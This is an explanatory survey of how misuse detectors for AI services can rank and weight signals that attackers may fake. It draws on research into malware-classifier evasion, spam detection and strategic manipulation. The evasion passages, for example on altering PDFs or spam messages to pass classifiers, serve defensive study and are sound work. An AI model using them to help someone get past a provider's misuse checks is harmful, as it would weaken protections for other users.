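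The provider can limit this reuse by finding what the fake accounts have in common. If it blocks the method of faking signal A after 50 accounts, each account costs the attacker 42 and the operation loses money. A signal that takes skill or software to fake is therefore expensive to fake only if the provider can block the method.

The reward for faking a signal also changes with the detector. In Rajan and Xiong's model, a lender with better data offers better terms to borrowers who look creditworthy, which gives other borrowers more reason to look creditworthy too. If borrowers can see how much data the lender collects, the lender may choose to collect less, even when the data are free. A signal that was hardly worth faking can therefore attract manipulation once a provider starts granting more access based on it.

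### Features an attack cannot do without

The stylised cost functions that Vorobeychik describes usually measure how far the features move, not whether the attack still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) give examples from malware in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Adding many instructions that do nothing changes a program a lot without affecting its function, whereas removing one tag may disable it. They call a feature *conserved* if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the attack.

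The idea was tested on detectors of malicious PDF files. An attack program called EvadeML repeatedly altered each of 100 malicious files and checked on an isolated machine that the file still behaved maliciously. A detector's robustness was the share of these files for which evasion failed.

A common way to strengthen a detector is to generate evasions, add them to the training data, retrain and repeat. Producing working files is slow, so researchers often simulate evasion by changing the numerical features directly. Tong and colleagues compared both methods on SL2013 and Hidost, two detectors that examine how the parts of a file are connected.

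| Training | SL2013 robustness | Hidost robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated evasions, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated evasions, conserved features stay fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Working evasions from EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

Detectors trained on files produced by EvadeML resisted EvadeML well but resisted other attacks poorly. Most of them had 0% robustness against one attack that only added features, while detectors trained with conserved features held fixed stopped every attempt. Training on simulated attacks that could change any feature was enough to protect two other detectors, which read a file's content instead of its structure. The benefit of identifying conserved features therefore depends on what a detector measures.

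Only 8 of the 6,087 features in SL2013 were conserved. A detector that used only those 8 stopped every EvadeML attempt but was worse at catching ordinary malware. At a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of undisguised malicious ones. Many harmless files contain the same features, because the functions that malware needs also have legitimate uses.

Conserved features were also hard to find statistically. A standard method for selecting the 8 most useful features picked only 3 conserved ones. Tong and colleagues explain that features strongly associated with malware often reflect an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy for the attacker to correct.

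A conserved feature can still fail if the detector measures it badly. Tong and colleagues exploited a flaw in how one content-based detector read files, and the version that used only conserved features caught nothing. The malware still needed the function, but the detector no longer recognised it. A version that used all the features, trained with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98%. It seems safer to use conserved features to predict what attackers will leave unchanged than to rely on them alone.

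### The Pyramid of Pain

Attackers who break into networks leave many traces, most of which they could change and still carry out the attack. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks these traces by how much trouble attackers face when a defender detects and blocks them, with the easiest to replace at the bottom.

| Level, from the top | What the attacker must do after losing it |
|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (ways of working) | Learn new behaviour |
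| Tools | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Network and host artefacts (distinctive traces of a tool) | Work out what gave the tool away and change it |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, which can take a day or two to spread |
| IP addresses | Switch to another, with very little effort |
| Hash values (fingerprints of exact files) | Change any part of the file |

Bianco wrote the post after the security company Mandiant published details of a hacking group. He saw defenders discussing the long list of the group's domain names while paying less attention to information about more than 40 of its tools. Blocking the domain names would have caused the group little trouble.

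This ranking is based on practical experience. Bianco gives reasons for each level but no measurements. Rydzynski and Demboski report in *Summiting the Pyramid of Pain by sharing TTP detections in real time* that analysts broadly accept that attackers can easily change the bottom three levels. The bottom level is obviously easy to change, because changing a single bit of a file gives it a new hash. The claim that behaviour is hardest to change depends more on judgement, since an attacker may already know several ways of doing the same job. Measured costs are available for only a few settings, including spam on Twitter and a field experiment in Kenya.

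Signals near the top of the pyramid are also harder for defenders to use. According to Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, behaviour is difficult to identify and most security tools are poorly suited to detecting it. The pyramid also doesn't measure how hard these signals are for honest people to change, and the single-crossing condition requires that difficulty to differ between honest people and attackers. A professional tester uses many of the same techniques as an intruder and would find them just as hard to give up.

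### Four signals compared

Anyone can claim a profession without effort, so the claim cannot separate honest users from malicious ones. It is harder to fake when the provider asks for evidence, such as a reply from an employer's email address. An employee can easily send that reply, but a malicious user who doesn't work there has to compromise or deceive someone who does.

Account age is better, because honest users acquire it without trying, while a malicious sender has to wait, or else buy or steal an old account. Waiting delays the first attack but makes each further account almost no harder to obtain, because accounts can age in parallel. A thousand accounts that a sender opens today will all be a year old in a year. Requiring a history of ordinary use adds work for each account, although software can probably produce much of that history.

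An honest user gives up a few minutes and some privacy to submit an identity document, while a forger needs money or skill and risks prosecution. How large this difference is depends on how the provider checks the document. If the provider only looks at a photograph, a convincing image is enough, but if it checks the issuer's records, the forger needs a real person's details. A genuine document shows who a user is, but not what they intend to do. A malicious user willing to give their own name therefore gives up no more than an honest user does, apart from the risk that investigators will later trace the misuse to them.

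The harmful output itself is the closest of the four to a conserved feature. An intruder who needs a working attack cannot stop asking for it without losing the benefit, and having many accounts does not reduce that loss. The intruder can still settle for less, like the user who asked only for general explanations. An engineer who needs the same output to test a server would also lose by giving it up, so the output indicates what a provider may need to control but not which users are malicious.

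### What generative AI makes cheaper

The best evidence on whether generative AI makes signals easier to fake comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. An employer there may receive around 60 applications within minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so even a little information beyond the price is useful. Before language models, a letter written for a particular job provided some of that information because it took effort to write. According to Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), Galdin and Silbert first showed that the similarity between a letter and the job post predicted who got hired.

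Cui and colleagues studied what happened when a jobs website introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. They had data on which applicants could use the tool and which applications they used it for. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* reports that the study covered over 5 million letters for 100,000 jobs, and that applicants with access to the tool wrote stronger letters. Anyone could now write in minutes the kind of letter that had once taken a strong candidate hours.

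*Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The improvement did not lead to more interviews, because it was mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. The study concludes that language models make letters less informative. Its results are probably conservative because it used a free version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, as one of the researchers says in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*.

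AI does damage mainly by making the costs equal. In the documentation example, where access was worth 10 to both users, any requirement above 2.5 pages and up to 10 separated the engineer from the intruder. If AI halved the cost per page for both, the range would shift to between 5 and 20 pages, and the provider could ask for more pages. But if AI reduced the cost per page to 0.1 for both, each would be willing to write up to 100 pages, and no requirement would separate them. Results showing that weaker applicants gain most suggest that the second case is closer to what happens with text.

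These studies of job applicants show that a detailed, well-written explanation is much weaker evidence of effort or expertise than it used to be. A provider that responded by asking for longer explanations would mostly create more work for honest users who write their own. Because job applicants are not attackers, the studies cannot show how often malicious users invent a convincing professional background.

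There is much less evidence on documents and identities. Rajan and Xiong cite a 2024 news report that FraudGPT, a criminal counterpart of ChatGPT, can generate realistic counterfeit IDs, false identities and financial statements. They give no price and no success rate against an actual identity check. A realistic image makes it easier to pass a check that relies on appearance, but it does not create a matching entry in the issuer's records.

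AI may also have made the middle levels of Bianco's pyramid easier for attackers to change. When Bianco described the pyramid, replacing a tool that defenders had learned to recognise took a programmer's time. A model that can rewrite software reduces the skill and time required. It does much less to shorten the wait for an account to age or reduce the risk of using a real identity, and a malicious user who needs a working attack still has to obtain one.

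## Ranking signals by information and by cost of manipulation

A signal that is hard to fake is useful only if malicious senders show it more often than honest ones do. Providers therefore have to consider both how hard a signal is to fake and how informative it is, but the standard ranking methods measure only informativeness.

### Three signals before and after senders respond

Suppose a provider has records of 100 malicious and 100 honest accounts and is considering three signals: requests with no stated purpose, an account less than a month old, and a link to infrastructure it has banned, such as a server that a banned user rented.

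Information gain measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about whether an account is malicious. If a share p of a group is malicious, the uncertainty (entropy) is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when half the accounts are malicious and 0 when all are malicious or all are honest. Suppose a group has 100 malicious and 100 honest accounts, and 80 of the malicious ones and 10 of the honest ones state no purpose. The entropy is 0.50 bits among these 90 accounts and 0.68 bits among the other 110, for a weighted average of 0.60 bits. The entropy of the whole group was 1 bit, so the information gain is 0.40 bits.

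The chi-square statistic compares the actual counts with the counts expected if the signal were unrelated to misuse. If it were unrelated, about 45 of the 90 accounts without a purpose would be malicious and 45 honest, but the actual counts are 80 and 10. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its expected count, for accounts with and without a purpose. Here it is 99, and a higher number means a stronger association.

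The AUC of a yes-or-no signal is 0.5 plus half the gap between its rates among malicious and honest senders. Here the gap is 0.70, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.70/2 = 0.85.

| Signal | Malicious accounts with it | Honest accounts with it | Gap | Information gain | Chi-square | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 0.40 | 99 | 0.850 |
| New account | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 0.28 | 69 | 0.775 |
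| Link to banned infrastructure | 40% | 1% | 39 points | 0.21 | 47 | 0.695 |

The missing purpose ranks first and the banned infrastructure ranks last on every measure in the table. But the records come from a time when nobody had a reason to hide these signals, so the ranking describes senders who had not yet started hiding them.

Now suppose the provider starts flagging accounts for these signals and malicious users find out, while honest users behave as before. Stating a purpose takes no effort, so all the malicious users do it. Getting an older account takes money or time, which is worth it for half of the malicious users who had a new one. Replacing the banned infrastructure costs more than evasion is worth to any of them, so none of them do it.

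| Signal | Malicious accounts that still have it | Honest accounts with it | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | 0% | 10% | 70 points | −10 points |
| New account | 30% | 5% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Link to banned infrastructure | 40% | 1% | 39 points | 39 points |

The order has reversed. A missing purpose was the best signal but is now worse than useless, since everyone the provider flags for it is honest. Information gain alone would not show this, because it does not distinguish evidence of misuse from evidence of honesty. It is still slightly positive (0.05 bits) for a missing purpose, which is now weak evidence of honesty.

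Ranking by likelihood ratio would have put the banned infrastructure first from the start, because its ratio before anyone responds is 40, compared with 8 and 12 for the other signals. That is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. If only 0.5% of honest users left out their purpose, the missing purpose would have a likelihood ratio of 160 and rank first on every measure, but it would still stop working as soon as malicious users began to state a purpose.

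The new order also depends on how many senders respond. If only a quarter of the malicious users who gave no purpose realised that it mattered and began giving one, 60% of malicious accounts would still lack a stated purpose. The gap would be 50 points, still the largest of the three. A signal that senders can easily change is fragile, but it remains useful until they learn about it.

Ranking signals by cost of manipulation alone would be no better. If nobody can change a feature that 2% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones have, the gap is only 1 percentage point, both before and after senders respond. The useful measure is the gap that remains after they respond, and estimating it requires both the original rates and the costs of manipulation.

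### Grading Twitter features for robustness

*Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013) ranked features by informativeness and graded how hard each was to evade. The researchers collected nearly 486,000 Twitter accounts and over 14 million tweets. They flagged accounts if more than 10% of their collected tweets linked to malicious or phishing websites, then checked them by hand, which left 2,060 spammers. They did not count ordinary advertisers.

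Yang and colleagues first rebuilt four existing detectors, which missed about 25% to 40% of the spammers. The missed spammers had more followers and posted more tweets than spammers in general, so they looked more like ordinary users. The researchers take this as a sign of deliberate evasion. It is weak evidence by itself, because a detector that relies on follower counts will tend to miss spammers with many followers, however they got them. But the researchers also found eight websites selling followers for $0.0049 to $0.0490 each, so 2,000 followers would cost about $10 to $98.

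They define the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is the spammer's cost of avoiding detection by that feature and P(F) is the profit from the spamming. The cost includes money, time and the work of posting tweets or following accounts. The profit depends on how many accounts the spammer can follow and how many malicious tweets they can post.

The URL ratio, the share of an account's tweets that contain a link, shows how the formula works. To post 100 malicious links while keeping the ratio at 10%, a spammer must post 1,000 tweets. Software can post the other 900 for almost nothing, so the cost is small compared with the profit, and the feature gets a low grade.

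Account age gets a high grade because nobody can change an account's creation date. A spammer could buy an old account, but Yang and colleagues cite a price of $1,550 for one with just over 1,390 followers. That is about $1.12 per follower, more than 20 times the highest price for followers alone.

Betweenness centrality also gets a high grade. It measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others in the network of who follows whom. Spammers who follow strangers at random connect people who otherwise have no link, which raises their score. They could lower it by choosing more carefully whom to follow, but this would take time and skill, and it would leave them with fewer potential victims.

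The table combines these grades with each feature's rank among the 18 in Yang and colleagues' own detector, where 1 is the most informative.

| Feature | Rank by information gain | Rank by chi-square | Rank by AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 1 (tied) | 8 | 7 | High |
| URL ratio | 4 (tied) | 3 | 2 | Low |
| Betweenness centrality | 3 | 18 | 17 | High |

The URL ratio, like the missing purpose in the earlier example, is informative but easy to change. Account age is fairly informative and hard to change. Betweenness centrality is harder to judge because it ranks third by information gain but last by chi-square. Yang and colleagues do not explain this disagreement, but they warn that a feature's rank is unrelated to its robustness.

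A small change in how a detector calculates a feature can make it much harder to fake. Yang and colleagues gave a low grade to the average number of followers among the accounts a user follows. This average tends to be lower for spammers, but they can raise it by following a few celebrities. Another feature divides the number of accounts a user follows by the median number of followers those accounts have. To change the median, a spammer would need about half of the accounts they follow to be popular ones. That is hard for a spammer who follows thousands of people, so they gave this feature a high grade.

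### What the grades leave out

Yang and colleagues tested their features on the 2,060 spammers and 20,000 other accounts. A random forest, which combines the verdicts of many decision trees, gave these results:

| Features | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 existing features | 73.7% | 1.3% |
| The same 8 and 10 new ones | 84.8% | 0.4% |

Three other types of classifier also caught more spammers with the new features. This is good evidence that the features were informative, but not that they were robust. Each test trained the classifier on some of the accounts and applied it to the rest, so all the spammers came from a time when no detector used the new features, and they had no reason to manipulate their betweenness centrality. Yang and colleagues had also graded three of the ten new features as easy to evade, so the tests cannot show how much of the improvement would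 have remained once spammers adapted.

They also ran a detector on 3,500 new accounts and checked the 70 that it flagged. They report that 62 of these flags (88.6%) were correct, but only 37 of the accounts posted spam. The other 25 were suspicious advertisers, which they had deliberately not counted as spammers when they built the training data. If only accounts that posted spam count, about 53% of the flags were correct.

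The grades are judgements. The only cost data Yang and colleagues had were market prices for followers and accounts, and they did not measure spammers' profits. They call the model a first attempt and say that better estimates would require research into how spammers make money. The grades are also not entirely consistent. Yang and colleagues give the ratio of accounts followed to followers a medium grade in their table, but in the text they say that spammers can evade it for little money and describe its robustness as low.

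A more basic difficulty is that a malicious user only has to get past the classifier as a whole. Suppose a detector gives 3 points for a missing purpose, 4 for a new account and 5 for a link to banned infrastructure, and flags anyone with 6 or more. A malicious user with all three signals has 12 points. Stating a purpose brings the score down to 9, and switching to an older account brings it down to 5, which is below the threshold even though the link is still there. A feature that is very hard to change protects the detector only if changing the easier ones isn't enough to avoid being flagged.

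Profit also depends on evading the whole detector. A spammer who changes an account's URL ratio earns nothing if the account's age still gets it suspended, so subtracting the full profit from the cost of manipulating each feature counts the same profit many times. It would make more sense to compare the profit with the cost of the cheapest combination of changes that gets past the classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues did in their spam model.

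### Later spambots

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tested Yang and colleagues' approach on newer accounts. They rebuilt the classifier, trained it on its original data and applied it to two groups of "social spambots", their term for automated accounts that closely imitate people. One group had 991 accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. These accounts used stolen photos, had detailed biographies and thousands of followers, and posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos. They all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. The other group had 464 accounts that mixed advertisements for products on Amazon with harmless tweets.

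The classifier caught 17.0% of the first group and 40.9% of the second, and flagged about 15% of genuine accounts in each test. Cresci and colleagues also paid 247 people to classify accounts one at a time, and used the majority verdict of at least three people for each account. They recognised 91% of traditional spambots but only 24% of social spambots. Twitter had removed few of the social spambots. Between 95.2% and 99.6% of the accounts in three groups of them still existed when the researchers checked, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts.

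This shows how badly a detector can do on later senders, but not how much of the decline was due to evasion. The original spammers linked to malicious websites, whereas the Rome accounts were used to make a politician look popular. Their features might have differed from the original spammers' even if their operators did not know about the classifier. The groups are also not a random sample of later spambots, so the figures do not give the detection rate for all Twitter spam.

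Comparing accounts worked much better. An earlier method by Cresci and some of the same colleagues turns each account's actions into a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It caught 97.2% of the Rome group and 85.8% of the Amazon group, with hardly any false positives. Another method, which grouped accounts with similar patterns of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, caught 94.4% and 93.5%. A third method also grouped accounts, but relied mostly on the text of their tweets and caught only 35.8% and 30.6%. Grouping accounts was therefore not enough, and the choice of what to compare also mattered.

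The sequence method does well because the operators needed the accounts to act together. Each account can look ordinary, but the campaign gains nothing from a thousand accounts that never retweet the candidate, so the coordination is close to a conserved feature. However, the test probably overstates how well these methods work. Cresci and colleagues had confirmed which accounts were spambots by comparing them with one another, so the test included only spambots that such a comparison can reveal. Half of each test set also belonged to a single coordinated group, whereas a real platform would have to find the group among millions of unrelated accounts.

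### Why dropping signals can help the attacker

A detector rarely uses every available signal. Choosing a subset, called feature selection, saves computation and reduces the risk that the detector learns accidental patterns in its training data. The usual approach keeps the most informative signals and drops those that add little accuracy.

Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, show why dropping less informative features can make a detector easier to evade. An attacker can often substitute one feature for another that serves the same purpose, for example by writing "cash" instead of "money". A detector that uses both words still finds a suspicious word after the swap, but if the designer dropped "cash" because "money" was slightly more informative, the swap removes the evidence.

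Common cost functions don't account for this because they add up the changes to each feature, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik group features that an attacker can exchange for one another into equivalence classes and assign zero cost to swaps within a class. Under this cost function, simulated attacks on a spam filter had a much lower cost, and the reduction was greater when the classes were larger. A provider that ignores substitution will therefore overestimate how hard its detector is to evade.

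They then tested how many features a detector should keep. They ranked features by the gap between their frequencies in malicious and harmless examples, as in the three-signal example, and trained four types of classifier on different numbers of top-ranked features. The main test used emails from the energy company Enron, with between 5 and 1,000 features. A simulated attacker then altered each spam message, with limits on how many times it could query the classifier and how much it could change the message.

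A designer would normally stop adding features where the error rate first reached its minimum without an attacker, but the best number of features tended to be higher when an attacker was present. Evasion could account for most of the remaining errors when much of the traffic was malicious, and substitution could increase errors further.

The simpler of Li and Vorobeychik's two proposed remedies replaces each equivalence class with a single feature, such as "contains any of these words", so that swapping words within the class doesn't change the feature. On the Enron emails, this often did significantly better than two existing methods designed to account for an attacker, but it did relatively poorly on emails from a linguistics mailing list.

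The other remedy is a Stackelberg game like the one in Hardt and colleagues' model. The defender chooses a classifier, the program computes how different attackers would respond, and the defender adjusts the classifier until no new attacks appear. The method also penalises complexity, so it keeps extra features only when they reduce errors enough to outweigh the penalty. It beat the alternatives in every case tested, and used more features when attackers could make more queries. However, the attackers in these tests followed the procedure the defender had planned for, and the researchers knew which features were interchangeable, whereas a real defender would have to discover both.

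The same reasoning applies to signals about accounts. To avoid using a new account, a malicious user might buy an old one or use a stolen API key, and a detector that checks only the creation date would miss both. A broader signal, such as a sudden change in an account's activity, could catch both, but it would also flag honest users who start a new project.

### Choosing signals with evasion in mind

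Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, include the attacker in the choice of features. For a fixed number of features, their method looks for the subset θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G(θ) is the accuracy on data that nobody has manipulated. S(θ) is the *hardness of evasion*, the average smallest number of changes that gets a malicious example past the classifier. The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer is willing to give up for a detector that is harder to evade.

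Suppose subset A gives 97% accuracy and takes 4 changes to evade, while subset B gives 96% and takes 8. Zhang and colleagues divide each subset's hardness of evasion by the highest among the candidates, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.97 + 0.25 = 1.22 for A and 0.96 + 0.5 = 1.46 for B. This method therefore chooses B, whereas ordinary feature selection would choose A.

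Since there are too many subsets to try them all, the method adds or removes one feature at a time. At each step, it retrains the classifier for every candidate and simulates attacks on it. Because this measures how hard it is to get past the whole classifier, it avoids one of the problems with Yang and colleagues' grades, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues tested a quicker measure, how evenly a classifier spreads its weight over many features, which other researchers had suggested makes it harder to evade. Across 200 classifiers, they found almost no correlation between this measure and difficulty of evasion in the simulated attacks.

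Zhang and colleagues tested the method on spam, using a public collection of about 75,000 emails. The classifiers could choose from 500 words, and the attacker could change up to 20 words in each message. They measured the detection rate at a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate emails. The new method performed about as well as ordinary selection without an attack, and always significantly better under attack.

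Better selection made evasion harder whether the attacker knew the classifier exactly or had to build an imitation from 500 other emails. But even with the imitation, an attacker who knew which words the classifier used and could change 20 of them got past it almost every time.

The results were less clear for malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any, since that might break the file. The new method usually did better under attack. Most of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had only an imitation of the classifier, but few were when the attacker knew the classifier exactly.

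In the PDF test, the method mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files than in harmless ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts, but can easily add keywords that are common in harmless files. How hard a signal is to fake can therefore depend on whether the sender needs to raise or lower it.

### Different costs for different changes

Zhang and colleagues give every change the same cost, so adding one word costs as much as adding any other. That is reasonable for a list of words but not for a mixture of stated purposes, account ages and infrastructure. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let experts give each feature one cost for raising it and another for lowering it. For example, malware writers can easily remove a digital signature from a program, but adding one from Microsoft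 is much harder. The costs fall into four categories, from negligible to high, and the training method assumes that attackers can make larger changes where the cost is lower.

The method builds decision trees, which classify examples through a series of cut-offs. Ordinary training picks the cut-off that best separates malicious from harmless examples. Chen and colleagues pick the cut-off that best separates them after attackers have made the changes available to them. They illustrate this with a set of six examples. One cut-off classifies all six correctly, but attackers can move two of them across it, which reduces accuracy to 66.6%. Another cut-off misclassifies one example, but attackers can't move any across it, so accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

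They tested the method on malicious links posted on Twitter, with features such as how often attackers reused the same servers. Their best model raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of a model with ordinary training. This figure is for the lowest-cost way to evade the whole model, so it avoids the mistake of treating each feature separately. But the costs are expert judgements, so a spammer would not necessarily have to spend 10.6 times as much money.

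When Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers could make larger changes, accuracy generally fell and false positives rose, but the model did not necessarily become harder to evade. They had to try 19 models to find a good balance. A provider that assumes attackers can greatly change every signal may therefore flag more honest users without gaining any protection.

A provider should not drop a signal just because senders can manipulate it. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) study this question for Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses, and the government has removed some of the easily exaggerated ones from its payment formula. Kaur and colleagues prove that excluding features only because they can be manipulated is generally not the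 best policy. The decision also depends on how much a feature improves predictions beyond what the other features provide, and a useful but manipulable feature may be worth keeping with less weight.

One of their examples has four features. The first is highly predictive and easy to manipulate, the second is closely correlated with it but harder to manipulate, and the other two are moderately predictive and hard to manipulate. The best choice is to drop only the first feature, because the second preserves most of its information. If the correlation were weak, dropping the first would lose too much information unless that feature were extremely easy to manipulate.

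This result is consistent with Li and Vorobeychik's warning about dropping features, because the two concern different kinds of substitute. An attacker can replace "money" with "cash" in a spam message and serve the same purpose, so a detector that drops "cash" as a feature gives the attacker a way to avoid detection. Kaur and colleagues' second feature is a substitute that the detector can use, since it provides much of the same information and is harder for the sender to change.

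A provider cannot tell which kind it is dealing with from a ranking of individual signals. In the three-signal example, the new-account signal still had a 25-point gap after senders responded. If nearly all the malicious users with new accounts also have links to banned infrastructure, the provider could ignore account age and lose very little. But if the two groups are mostly different people, ignoring account age would let up to 30% of malicious users go undetected.

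## How much weight to give a signal that can be manipulated

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that the best weight for a useful but manipulable signal is usually lower than the weight a provider would estimate from its own data.

### Why more weight means less information

In the model, a designer sees one signal x from each sender and chooses a response y. The designer wants y to match a hidden quantity η (eta) and loses (y − η)² if it does not, while every sender wants y to be as high as possible. For an AI provider, η could be how far a user can be trusted, x a trust score based on the account's behaviour, and y the amount of access the user gets. The designer uses a linear rule:

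Y = βx + β₀

The weight β is how much the response rises when the signal rises by one unit, and β₀ is a constant. Senders know the rule and respond with:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ (gamma) is a sender's *gaming ability*, meaning both skill at changing the signal and willingness to do so. The number m is how easy the signal is for everyone to manipulate. The formula follows if a sender gains β for each unit the signal rises and loses b²/(2mγ) by raising it b units. Each extra unit adds more to the loss than the last, so the sender stops at b = mβγ.

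Suppose m is 1 and two users apply for access. Anna has a trustworthiness of 2 and no gaming ability, and Ben has a trustworthiness of 0 and a gaming ability of 2. With a weight of 1, Ben raises his signal by 2, so both users have a signal of 2. To tell them apart, the designer has to put less weight on the signal. With a weight of 0.5, Ben raises his signal by only 1, so Anna's signal is 2 and Ben's is 1.

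If all senders had the same gaming ability, their signals would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract that amount through β₀. Signals lose information when senders differ in gaming ability, because a high signal may then come from a trustworthy sender or a skilled manipulator. Spence's separating equilibrium avoids this problem because his workers differ in only one hidden trait.

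### A worked case

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. With the best choice of β₀, the designer's average loss is:

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from passing on only part of the real differences between senders. The second is the loss from manipulation, which grows quickly as the weight rises because senders manipulate more and the response becomes more sensitive to their manipulation.

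The *fixed-point rule* is optimal for the data senders produce under that same rule. To find it, suppose a designer collects data under some weight β and fits a new rule to those data. The signal's variance is then 1 + β², of which only 1 comes from η, so the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + β²). This equals β when β is about 0.68. The best committed rule minimises the loss itself, which requires 2β³ + β = 1, or a weight of about 0.59.

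The total loss is also the sum of the error that would remain even if the designer made the best linear use of the signal and the extra error from not doing so.

| Rule | Weight | Loss from poor information | Loss from using it badly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed-point rule | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
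| Trust the signal fully | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Trusting the signal fully is as bad as ignoring it. The fixed-point rule is much better and makes the best use of the data it gets, but those data are worse than they need to be. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 reduces the loss from poor information by about 0.021 and increases the loss from underusing the signal by only 0.004. Further reductions help until the weight reaches 0.59.

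The best committed rule is hard to keep. Senders manipulate less under it, so the signal becomes more reliable, and the weight that best fits the data is about 0.74. If the designer switched to that weight, the loss would fall to 0.258 until senders responded. The loss would then rise to about 0.370, which is worse than under either rule.

Commitment reduces the loss by only 9% in this case, and it doesn't reduce the weight much either. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is always between 79% and 100% of the fixed-point weight. The gap is widest for signals that are very easy to manipulate, but both weights approach zero for those signals, so most of the reduction in weight comes from accounting for manipulation at all rather than from commitment.

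### How well the model fits misuse detection

The designer in Frankel and Kartik's model can adjust the response by any amount, but a provider often has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a request. A single cut-off cannot be made less steep, so the advice about weights applies more directly to graded responses, such as extra monitoring or limits on some capabilities, and to the weights inside a suspicion score. Commitment is still valuable with a single cut-off, as in the earlier example where the provider had to keep its cut-off at 45 even though 50 looked better from its records.

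The model also counts all errors equally. If 100 accounts in a million are malicious, a rule could have a very small average loss and still give all 100 full access, so a provider would have to count those errors more heavily. Frankel and Kartik describe the model as deliberately stylised and their point as qualitative. In slides also called *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that nonlinear rules can typically do better than the linear ones they study.

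Malicious users probably have more gaming ability, since someone planning a crime has more reason to disguise an account than someone writing a school essay. In the model, this is a negative correlation between η and γ. Frankel and Kartik's example is that online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also sell worse products. The best weight is still below every positive fixed-point weight, but it can be above 1. If the least trustworthy users raise their signals most, everyone's signals move closer together, and the designer has to exaggerate the remaining differences to recover the original ones. This happens only when manipulation is mild compared with the natural differences between senders.

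A negative correlation between the two traits can also make commitment far more valuable. In an extreme case, with a correlation close to −1, the fixed-point rule is hardly better than ignoring the signal, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

A provider might also want to treat manipulation itself as evidence. Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who cares directly about gaming ability, such as a college that thinks the ability to prepare for a test predicts success in later courses. Putting more weight on the signal reveals more about that ability. With m at 1 and uncorrelated traits, the best weight rises above the fixed-point weight once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to match. This designer rewards gaming ability, but a provider would want to penalise it. The provider cannot do that with one signal, because malicious users would stop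 raising their trust scores if they learned that high scores attracted suspicion. It needs other evidence of manipulation, such as many accounts changing the same habit soon after a rule changed.

Manipulation by honest users can be informative too. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gives a constructed yes-or-no example with two behaviours. The first is slightly informative initially but easy for undeserving people to change, while the second is initially uninformative but easy only for deserving people to change. A standard decision tree uses the first behaviour and classifies 18% of people correctly once they respond. A tree trained to account for their response uses the second and classifies everyone correctly, because only deserving people change that behaviour. The example is artificial, but a provider uses the same idea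 when it asks for evidence that honest users can produce more easily than malicious ones.

Commitment also helps only if it changes how senders behave. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a market with many lenders, a bank that deliberately underused credit data would only put itself at a disadvantage, so the market would tend towards the fixed-point rule. An AI provider may be in a similar position if malicious users prepare their accounts to satisfy several companies at once, because one company's restraint would then do little to reduce manipulation.

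### Several signals

Real detectors combine many signals, and Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the model to this case. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, each sender in Ball's model has a separate natural level and gaming ability for every signal. Ball mainly studies how to combine the signals into one score when the scorer can commit to the weights but cannot control how the decision-maker uses the score. For example, a credit bureau produces scores, but lenders decide how to use them. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who can commit should respond less to every signal than the fixed-point rule does.

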